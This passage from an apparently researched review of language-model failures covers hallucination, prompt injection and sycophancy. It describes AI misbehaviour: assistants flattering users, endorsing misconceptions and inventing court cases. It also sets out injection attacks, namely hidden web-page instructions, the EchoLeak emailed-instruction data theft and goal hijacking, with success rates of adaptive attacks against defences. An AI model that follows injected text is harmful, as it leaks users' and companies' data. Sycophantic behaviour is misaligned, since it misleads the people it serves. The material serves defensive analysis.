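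With only one million mentions and the same 20%, the third term grows to 11.8 points and the guaranteed error falls to 7.7%. The paper's informal version, that a model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays if 20% appear once, therefore holds only in the limit of very large collections. The 20% is a share of mentions rather than people, so Einstein is counted every time he appears.

### Why tests reward guessing

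After pretraining, developers train the model further, often to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors largely to how the field grades models. They found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and each can answer 50 of them without guessing. The first responds "I don't know" to the rest and scores 50. The second guesses on the rest, gets five right and scores 55, but also makes 45 false statements. If developers choose the model with the higher score, they'll choose the second.

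The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t, such as 75%, in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a model is right with probability c, answering then earns it c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. At 75% the deduction is three points, although the paper prints two, which doesn't fit its formula. The cautious model still scores 50, and the guessing one drops to 55 − 135 = −80. Kalai and colleagues want this scoring added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because they expect separate hallucination tests to have little influence.

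This half of their account is less well supported than the mathematics. They show that guessing maximizes the score, but they don't train the same model under both scoring schemes and compare the results. Rohrbach and colleagues had in effect run a small version of that experiment in 2018. They compared five captioning systems under ordinary training and under training that directly optimized CIDEr, the score that had favoured a caption with an absent bench. With CIDEr training, three systems hallucinated more, one stayed the same and one improved slightly. In the worst case, the share of captions with an absent object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. These results are mixed and come from much simpler systems, but they mostly agree with the theory.

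### Invented cases and current error rates

In the best-known early case of harm, the plaintiff's lawyers in a New York lawsuit, *Mata v. Avianca*, submitted a filing in 2023 that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had replied that it was. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a demanding test with 950 opening questions, about a quarter of them on law and the rest on research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model generates follow-up questions, and the model under test must cite a source for every factual claim. For all but the programming questions, an automated judge splits the answers into single claims, fetches the full text of the cited documents, and checks that each source exists and supports the claim.

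Web search cut the share of claims that failed from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 in its "thinking" mode. Many of the remaining failures are hard for a reader to spot because the cited source is real but does not contain the detail attributed to it. Failure rates also rose in later turns as models built on their own earlier mistakes.

These figures are weak evidence about everyday use, since Fan and colleagues chose questions that call for obscure knowledge, and both models date from late 2025. The judge is also imperfect, agreeing with human annotators on whether a source supports a claim 87.9% of the time, compared with 92.5% between two humans. Errors of this size could shift the totals by several points but are unlikely to account for the gap between results with and without search.

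Other tests from 2026 give much lower rates because they ask for something different:

- *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) counts invented names of software packages in code written by five models. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The best model from a 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, so there is no sign of progress at the top.
- In *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), models analyse data that the researchers supply, and a hallucination is a true statement that the data do not support. Most models had none. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 4.08%.
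- Dilmegani, in *HALC-Bench*, an industry analyst's own test updated in August 2026, asks for a figure that a long document does not contain. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence for it 98.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%.

Accuracy scores are a poor substitute for any of these. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that on Google's FACTS benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on questions without search and 73.2% on a separate set with it. We can't tell from the first score whether the model made up most of its answers or often declined to answer.

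### Objections to the 2025 account

One objection concerns what the theory counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) examines the framework that Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, the basis for the later result. In that framework, a fact is whatever the source of the training documents can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a correct one. The 2025 version avoids this by treating errors as a separate set, which can consist of actual falsehoods, but it still assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues answer that the mistakes in real training text should only raise error rates. That seems right for a lower bound, but the theory still explains little about popular myths, where a model correctly reproduces training text that is wrong.

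A second dispute is whether hallucination is inevitable. Several researchers have argued that it is, but Kalai and colleagues say this is true only of models that have just finished the first stage of training. As a counterexample, they describe a system made of a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers. It outputs "I don't know" to any question that neither can answer, so it never hallucinates, but it would not be very useful. They also cite proofs by other researchers that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

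The package test shows this trade-off in practice. GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.51% of the requests and had the lowest share of responses with an invented package (2.15%), but it had the highest share of invented names among the packages it mentioned. A developer can lower the share of affected responses just by making the model refuse more often.

Fan and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly than Kalai and colleagues, treating an error such as 1 + 1 = 3 as faulty reasoning instead. Miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which Kalai and colleagues use as an example of hallucination, would probably not qualify under the narrower definition. The mathematics covers errors of every kind, so it holds under either definition. The narrower one is more useful for a worksheet because the two kinds of error need different controls. Spelling out the word fixes the count but doesn't help with a birthday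 that the model never saw.

### Two entries from 2019

To apply the coverage test, imagine an analyst in early 2020 examining a legal research assistant built on a language model. The analyst has the list by Siva Kumar and colleagues and has never seen a model invent a court case.

The entry "distributional shifts", about systems that cannot adapt to an unfamiliar environment, would prompt the analyst to ask what happens when lawyers bring questions unlike those in the tests, for example about a new statute or another country's law. The entry is useful but covers only part of the problem. The captioning system that named absent objects in 8.4% of captions on familiar material did so in 11.3% when the test photographs showed new combinations of objects. But the 8.4% error rate occurred without any shift. The theorem about facts seen once also does not depend on a shift, because it assumes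 that the training questions and the later ones come from the same distribution. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift as one of several causes of hallucination.

The entry describes the effects with the phrase "safety of the system" and the example of the agent that walked into lava. The analyst would probably write that accuracy falls in unfamiliar areas of law. Nothing in the entry would lead the analyst to consider an invented citation so convincing that a lawyer files it in court. The control would be to train and test the assistant on a wider range of questions. This should help with the new statute but would not stop the assistant from inventing a case in an area of law that was common in its training data.

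"Natural adversarial examples" looks like a worse match, since the entry is about a system that "misrecognizes" an input, and the assistant may understand the question well. However, the entry also names hard negative mining, which means searching for inputs that the system gets wrong. An analyst who did this with legal questions would probably find invented court cases within days. So the entry could pass the first question of the test, although more through the search method than through its description of the failure. Once the team had seen an invented case, it could also work out the effects itself.

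This entry is weakest on controls. The usual next step after finding hard cases is to add them, with the right answers, to the training data. But Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which training a model on new facts at first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it. A more promising control is to compare each output with its source. When Maynez and colleagues used an automatic check of this kind to choose among the four systems' summaries, the share of faithful ones rose from 26.9%, for the best single system, to 31.5%. The gain is modest, but a legal assistant can use an easier check and look up whether the cited case exists.

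## Prompt injection and the mixing of instructions with data, from 2022

A legal research assistant that looks up every case it cites can still go wrong if a document it reads contains an instruction and the model follows it. This is indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives in something the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the application.

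### First demonstrations

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, was told to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was itself an order to do something else, and GPT-3 carried out the order. It still did so when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. On 12 September, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

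Willison, a software developer, was worried because companies were already building products on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed. Three days later, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Twitter users soon got it to repeat nonsense, post a threat and reveal its instructions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists the hijacking.

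The company Preamble had noticed the weakness before Goodside. According to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May and made the report public on 22 September. Preamble had found it in classification tasks, the kind of work that the 2019 list mostly covered. But unlike an ordinary classifier, GPT-3 was not limited to a fixed set of labels, so an input could make it do something else entirely.

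Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, measured how often prompt injection attacks work. They added short, hand-written attacks to 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications. Goal hijacking, which means making the model output a phrase of the attacker's choosing, succeeded in 58.6% of attempts against one of the newer versions of GPT-3. Prompt leaking, which means making the model reveal the developer's instructions, succeeded in 23.6%.

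Both figures depend heavily on the attack. With different wording, prompt leaking fell to 2.9%, and goal hijacking rose to 70.0% when the chosen phrase was harmless. Hijacking succeeded in 13.8% to 30.5% of attempts on the four other versions of GPT-3. Perez and Ribeiro concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable, perhaps because they are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. But five versions are too few to establish a trend, and the second-weakest was easier to hijack than the third-weakest.

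### Instructions on a web page

In all these tests the attacker was also the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks by someone other than the user. Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, could read the page open in a user's browser. The team put instructions on a page that were invisible to people, and Bing Chat followed them. The team also demonstrated this kind of attack, indirect prompt injection, against code-completion tools and test applications it had built on GPT-4.

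An attacker can place the text on a website that turns up in search results, in a shared code library, in an email, or in a passage that the user copies and pastes without reading closely. Greshake and colleagues compared a model that processes such text to a computer that runs a stranger's program. The attack takes much less skill than earlier attacks on machine learning, because the attacker only has to write ordinary sentences and needs almost no knowledge of the model.

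Greshake and colleagues sorted the dangers by what the victim suffers, such as stolen data, fraud or a doctored summary, rather than by the attacker's technique, because they expected techniques to change. An analyst can therefore use their list to fill in the effect column of an FMEA. The list's weakness is its lack of numbers, since they showed that each attack could work but not how often it did.

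Indirect injection can happen without an attacker. Greshake and colleagues mention incidents in which retrieved text accidentally made a chatbot hostile. The 2019 list would class this failure as intentional or unintentional depending on whether there was an attacker, although the model does the same thing in both cases.

### One sequence of text

Prompt injection works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside text reach the model as one sequence, with no enforced boundary between them.

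Willison's *Prompt injection*, a post from April 2023, gives a harmless example. An application instructed GPT-3 to translate a text into French and return the result in a fixed data format. The text contained an instruction to use the English of an 18th-century pirate instead, and GPT-3 did so. The output was still in the required format, so a program that checked only the format would have accepted it.

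Training on examples of good answers makes a model more likely to follow the instructions in the preceding text. Here that text contained two incompatible instructions, one from the developer and one from a stranger, and the model had no reliable record of which was which. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) attributes the attack to the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, because it processes instructions and untrusted data in the same context.

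Developers can put markers around the outside text and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. This makes the model less likely to follow those instructions, but it still might. In 2022, one version of GPT-3 already accepted the instruction and the input in separate fields, and Willison reported that text in the input field could still override the instruction.

### The comparison with databases

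The older attack is SQL injection, named after the language programs use to send commands to a database. A carelessly written website builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a user name. If the visitor types part of a command instead of a name, the database may run it. Programmers prevent this with a parameterized query, which sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the name separately. The database then treats the name as a value, whatever it contains.

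Willison at first hoped for something similar in language models. Four days after proposing the name, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought a parameterized prompt would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to build with the design of language models at the time.

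The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also became more pessimistic. It had once suggested that prompt injection might be the SQL injection of the future, according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, called the comparison dangerous because it leads security staff to expect an equally complete fix. A database handles commands and data differently, so its developers can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next fragment of text, and every current remedy tries to add the distinction to a system that lacks it.

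David C prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program whose privileges an outsider misuses. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He tells developers to assume that some injections will succeed, limit the damage, and choose another technology if they cannot accept the remaining risk.

This argument is based on how present models work and is not a proof. David C says only that a complete fix may never come, and a model with a different internal design might keep the two kinds of text apart. His practical advice applies either way, because developers have to secure the products they are building now. The history of SQL injection is not very encouraging either. Attackers were using it in the 1990s, it peaked around 2010, and it became rare only after a decade of breaches had led developers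 to adopt safer defaults.

### EchoLeak

In 2025 the security firm Aim Security reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. An outsider could email instructions to an employee. When Copilot retrieved the email, it could follow the instructions, collect other data it had access to, and encode that data in a web request the outsider could observe. The employee did not have to click anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), titled after Aim Security's name for the flaw, describes it as the first case of this kind in a product already in use.

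Aim Security demonstrated the attack in a controlled test. Microsoft fixed the service on its own servers. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw. EchoLeak therefore shows that the attack could work against a major product, but is not evidence of actual losses. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the flaw's severity is also open to dispute, since Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

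Microsoft's entry in the public vulnerability database GCVE lists EchoLeak under a general class called "Injection", which covers programs that fail to neutralize "special elements" in text they pass on. This description fits SQL injection well, because that attack relies on characters with a special meaning, such as quotation marks, which a program can make harmless. An English sentence that gives an order has no such elements. David C cites a separate entry in the same classification scheme, for confused deputies, which seems to suit EchoLeak better.

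Flaws like this can also be hard to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. The stolen data would have left from the research service's servers, so an employer that monitored its own computers might have seen nothing. An analyst would have to give this row a high detection rating.

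### How well defences work

The best numbers on defences come from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences, ten meant to stop prompt injection and two aimed mainly at jailbreaks, in which users try to get content that the developer has forbidden.

Most developers had tested their defences against a fixed set of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that were not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises after each failure until one works. Some came from programs that rewrote failed attempts, and others came from a competition with more than 500 participants. The table gives the results of the automated attacks on seven of the ten defences against prompt injection.

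| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Sets trusted and untrusted text apart with markers | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model further on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard | A separate model flags suspicious text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model flags suspicious text | 71% |
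| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, and Meta SecAlign had let through 2%. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test where they could, so the rates cannot be used to rank the defences.

Developers who test a defence against a fixed collection of attacks can easily compare their results with earlier ones. Nasr and colleagues argue that such a test shows only that the defence stops old attacks, and that developers who train on those attacks may be fitting the model to the test. They assume, as computer security researchers have long done, that the attacker knows the system and has ample computing power.

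That assumption makes their results a poor estimate of everyday risk. The program that beat the detectors received each detector's confidence score after every attempt, which an outsider sending an email would rarely see. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to test whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break, and they accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. But the human competitors did well even with limited feedback. In a selected set of cases, they collectively broke every defence, while the search program succeeded in 69%.

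*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* objects to average success rates more generally. A rate of 1% across 100 attacks may mean that each attack works once in 100 attempts, or that one always works and the other 99 never do, in which case an attacker needs only that one. The paper therefore recommends reporting the probability p that a given attack succeeds, and estimates that near-certain success takes about 1/p attempts. This estimate is too low if the attempts are independent. With p at 1%, 100 attempts give only a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a 95% chance takes about 300. By either estimate, a defence that stops 99% of attempts offers little protection to a company that receives thousands of emails a day.

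Newer models have replaced those that Nasr and colleagues attacked, so their exact success rates are dated. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* summarises a year of test attacks on working agents, in which injection through outside content was still the most reliable way to compromise them. The report gives no success rates, so it can't show whether the defences have improved.

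None of the 12 defences limits what the surrounding software can do once the model has followed instructions in the wrong text. David C considers such limits the most important protection. He cites a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text. An assistant would therefore lose access to the company's files while reading a stranger's email. Nasr and colleagues did not test this approach, so their results do not count against it. Its drawback is that people often want an assistant to combine an outside email with internal documents.

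### Perturbation and reprogramming

The coverage test uses a hypothetical analyst in early 2020 who examines an assistant that reads incoming email and can search the company's files. The analyst has the 2019 list by Siva Kumar and colleagues. That list prescribes no remedies, so the analyst also has the threat model that Microsoft built around it, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), which prescribes remedies.

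The entry for perturbation attacks includes the example of a machine translator that mistranslates or omits a word after an attacker changes a few characters. Marshall and colleagues add spam filters that misclassify an email, which gives the analyst a reason to consider hostile text from outside. The analyst would probably add a row for senders who disguise an email so that the assistant misreads it.

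That row identifies the right attacker but describes a different failure. A translator under a perturbation attack still translates, only badly, whereas Willison's translator performed a different task. Marshall and colleagues describe the harm as damage to the model's performance as a classifier, so the analyst would expect missed spam or a poor summary, not leaked files. A security blogger interpreted the entry in much the same way in Embrace The Red's 2020 analysis, *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, describing it as a trick that makes the algorithm misclassify an image. That analysis was of an image classifier, so it is only weak evidence of what someone with an email assistant would have written.

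The controls also fit prompt injection badly. Marshall and colleagues recommend training on known attacks. Meta SecAlign was trained in roughly this way, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 96% of the time. They also suggest a minimum delay between queries, to slow down an attacker who needs many attempts, but the attacker can practise on another copy of the assistant and then send a single email. A third control, feature squeezing, runs the model on the original input and on a simplified version, and treats a large difference between the outputs as a sign of tampering. This can expose an attack that depends on fine detail, but an instruction in plain language would probably survive the simplification because the attack lies in its meaning.

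"Reprogramming" is a much closer match, since Goodside's sentence gave GPT-3 a new task, just as the crafted queries made an image classifier count squares. The analyst would probably record the failure, at least in its direct form. The effects are harder to infer from the entry, because its examples involve outsiders using somebody else's model for their own work. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, written later by the security consultancy NCC Group, still presents reprogramming as a way to take over a model's computing power.

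Another part of the threat model would help more with predicting the effects. Marshall and colleagues tell analysts to identify any action the product could take that might harm customers, and to ask whether an attacker could damage the company's reputation by forcing the product to take such actions. An analyst who applied those questions to the email assistant could well foresee that it might leak files.

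For reprogramming, Marshall and colleagues recommend checking who is calling the model, restricting access to it and closing offenders' accounts. They expect a team to be more likely to disable the account than to open a security incident. This advice would have been of some use to the start-up with the Twitter bot, which could have blocked the people abusing it. But the attacker who emails the assistant's owner has no account to close. The query comes from an authorized employee, so it passes the access check, and closing that employee's account would lock out the victim.

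## Sycophancy and training on human approval, from 2022

Unlike prompt injection, which requires text that competes with the developer's instructions, sycophancy can start with an ordinary question that reveals what the user would like to hear. Ajeya Cotra warned of it in 2021, and Ethan Perez and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) recount in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Perez and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions in which a user first states a view on politics, philosophy or language research, or gives a short biography. Models trained on human ratings of helpfulness tended to pick answers that suited the user. These results left open whether models did the same in ordinary use and whether the ratings caused it.

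### From comparisons to a trained model

Training on human preferences, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model on these choices, so that it can score any reply.
3. They adjust the language model to produce high-scoring replies more often, while limiting how far it moves from its earlier behaviour.

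Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when these steps make a model agree more with false claims. In the standard version of step 2, each reply y gets a score r(y) that fits the observed choices:

P(people prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

In an idealized step 3, the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(β·r(y)), where β is the strength of the optimization.

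Suppose a user states something false, and the model initially agrees in 30% of its replies and corrects the user in 70%. Raters who compare an agreeing reply with a correcting one pick the agreeing one 60% of the time. The agreeing reply's score is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With an optimization strength of β = 1, agreement rises from 30% to 39%, and with β = 5 it rises to 76%. If raters had picked the agreeing reply only 40% of the time, β = 5 would have cut agreement to 5%. The numbers are illustrative, but strong optimization can turn a mild preference into a large change in behaviour, in either direction.

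Training can reduce agreement even when raters prefer it in most comparisons. Under weak optimization, the effect depends on the average log-odds of raters preferring agreement to a correction. If raters prefer agreement 60% of the time over nine of ten possible corrections but only 1% of the time over the tenth, the average is slightly negative and training reduces agreement. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can make training increase agreement instead.

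Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the team then generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, generating more replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

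### Five assistants and 266 misconceptions

Sharma and colleagues, who worked mostly at Anthropic, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on tasks closer to everyday use:

- They asked for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. The feedback was more positive when the user claimed to like or to have written the text, and more negative when the user disliked it.
- They replied to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
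- They hinted at a wrong answer while stressing that they were unsure. This reduced accuracy by up to 27% (for LLaMA 2).
- They asked for an analysis of a famous poem and named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, although they could identify the real poet when asked.

The last test separates sycophancy from hallucination particularly well, because the team used only poems that each assistant could attribute correctly.

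The team then looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of replies from a collection of human comparisons that Anthropic had published. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more polite, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which reply people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, though, and people also tended to prefer truthful replies.

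"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also compared persuasive endorsements of 266 common misconceptions with corrections. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction in 95% of cases. This comparison favored the endorsement, which was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the correction was a single sentence such as "That seems wrong to me". Against a correction that gave reasons, the endorsement usually lost, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd-workers, who were not allowed to look anything up, also usually preferred the reasoned correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

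Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. Claude 2 gave biased feedback and repeated users' errors more often as its reinforcement learning progressed. But when the team used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, two of the three forms of sycophancy they measured declined. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier stages of training probably contribute to it.

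### How strongly people prefer agreement

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, doubt that human ratings broadly teach models to flatter. They count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification, since agreeing with a correct claim is helpful. In the Anthropic collection, the chosen reply was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a margin of 10.6 percentage points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects ratings in five countries. The margin was often largest where the user was right.

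These results weaken the simple explanation but don't rule out amplification. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply in the Anthropic collection won about 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the example above. But the relevant margin for sycophancy is the one when the user is wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, that margin was 3.4 points in the Anthropic collection, 23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

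Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because a rater who shares the prompt's mistake will prefer replies that confirm it. This would fit the Chatbot Arena figure. The overall margins fit less well, since Chatbot Arena's is smaller than Anthropic's.

AI judges can introduce biases of their own, though Shapira and colleagues suggest they may avoid those of human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps with rules for 20 such values, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases on average, compared with 36.93% under rules for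 the opposite values. The team had picked values likely to have this effect. Among 20 random values, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that the problem can arise, but doesn't measure how common it is.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company recognised a problem by Sunday, changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) late that night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy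 in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings come from the same people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest in that situation.

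| Check before release | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Results were generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some found that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety tests | They focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users |
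| Test for sycophancy | The release process did not include one |

OpenAI chose to rely on the good results from users despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

### A missing entry and a missing test

OpenAI knew about sycophancy before the rollout, but its release process did not require anyone to test for it. Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures, published on the day the rollout began, has no entry called sycophancy either. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o, its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Sharma and colleagues had also released their test questions 18 months earlier, with results for two OpenAI models. The episode therefore supports a narrower claim than the fault-tree experiments do, which is that a team can know about a failure and still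 not test for it if it is missing from the team's pre-release checklist.

Even with an entry, OpenAI might well have gone ahead with the launch. It had tests for hallucination and deception at the time, but used them more to track progress than to block a release. It might have used a sycophancy score the same way. The company overrode a warning from its testers, which suggests that the rules for deciding whether to launch mattered at least as much as the list of tests.

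Another explanation is that the existing checks had the same flaw as the training. OpenAI judges its user trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to win more thumbs-up ratings should do well in such a trial, whether or not its advice has improved. In an FMEA worksheet, a user trial should therefore get a poor detection rating for sycophancy.

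Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects further explanations from OpenAI staff. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, thought the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. These accounts are compatible with OpenAI's, but a faulty system message would be a separate cause that an audit of the reward signals could not find. All the evidence comes from OpenAI and its employees, and neither of the company's posts reports an experiment that separates the causes.

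OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when user trials look good.

### Effects on users

The harm in this episode is hard to measure because many users liked the replies. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how people's judgment changes when a model takes their side. They first tested 11 models on personal questions that have no reference answer and counted how often the replies explicitly approved of the user's actions.

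On 3,027 requests for advice, human answers affirmed the user 39% of the time, while the models averaged about 86%, or 47 percentage points higher. The headline result that models affirm users "50% more" than people do is easy to misread, since 86% is more than twice 39%. The human answers came from advice columnists and top-voted Reddit replies, so they are a demanding standard. The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 disputes in which Reddit readers had found the user in the wrong.

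The team then recruited 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. Some got a sycophantic model and others got one the team had made less agreeable. On a seven-point scale, the sycophantic group rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as higher in quality and trusted the model more. Users like these would presumably favor the sycophantic model if a company asked them for thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

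The experiment measured people's intentions and did not track whether anyone later apologized. Both groups also talked to a model, so part of the difference could come from the less agreeable model making people more contrite. The main findings held up in the version published in *Science*, where Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 participants. Lee explained in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* that a more neutral tone made no difference as long as the content stayed the same. Developers would therefore not solve the problem by only making the assistant sound less gushing.

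### Newer models and personal profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Some developers have therefore nearly eliminated the failure on this test, although newer flagship models have since come out. On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from those who seemed open to it.

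Adding a paragraph about the user directly before the message raised the rate in all 14 models, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect, and a long conversation about mathematics and science slightly reduced agreement. The profiles were synthetic and more explicit than much of what an assistant would remember about a real user, so the size of the effect in everyday use is uncertain. In 2025, OpenAI had found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

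### The 2019 entry on reward hacking

The entry closest to sycophancy in the list by Siva Kumar and colleagues is reward hacking, the mismatch between the stated reward and the intended one. The survey *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) also connects the two. For the coverage test, the analyst of early 2020 now examines a personal-advice assistant trained on human ratings.

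The entry applies literally, because the assistant has learned from a reward. An analyst who asks how a highly rated reply could still be bad advice may well note that people give high ratings to replies that tell them what they want to hear. The entry's only example would help less, because it points to a large collection of cases in which AI systems gamed their objectives but describes none of them. An analyst whose company bought the model may never learn how the supplier trained it, and would probably skip an entry about reinforcement learning.

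The "intended" reward is also somewhat unclear. Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences, not a failure of the reward model to learn them. If the analyst treats pleasing the raters as the goal, the specified and intended rewards match, so there is no mismatch to record. A mismatch can appear only if the analyst has first written down a separate goal, such as accurate advice.

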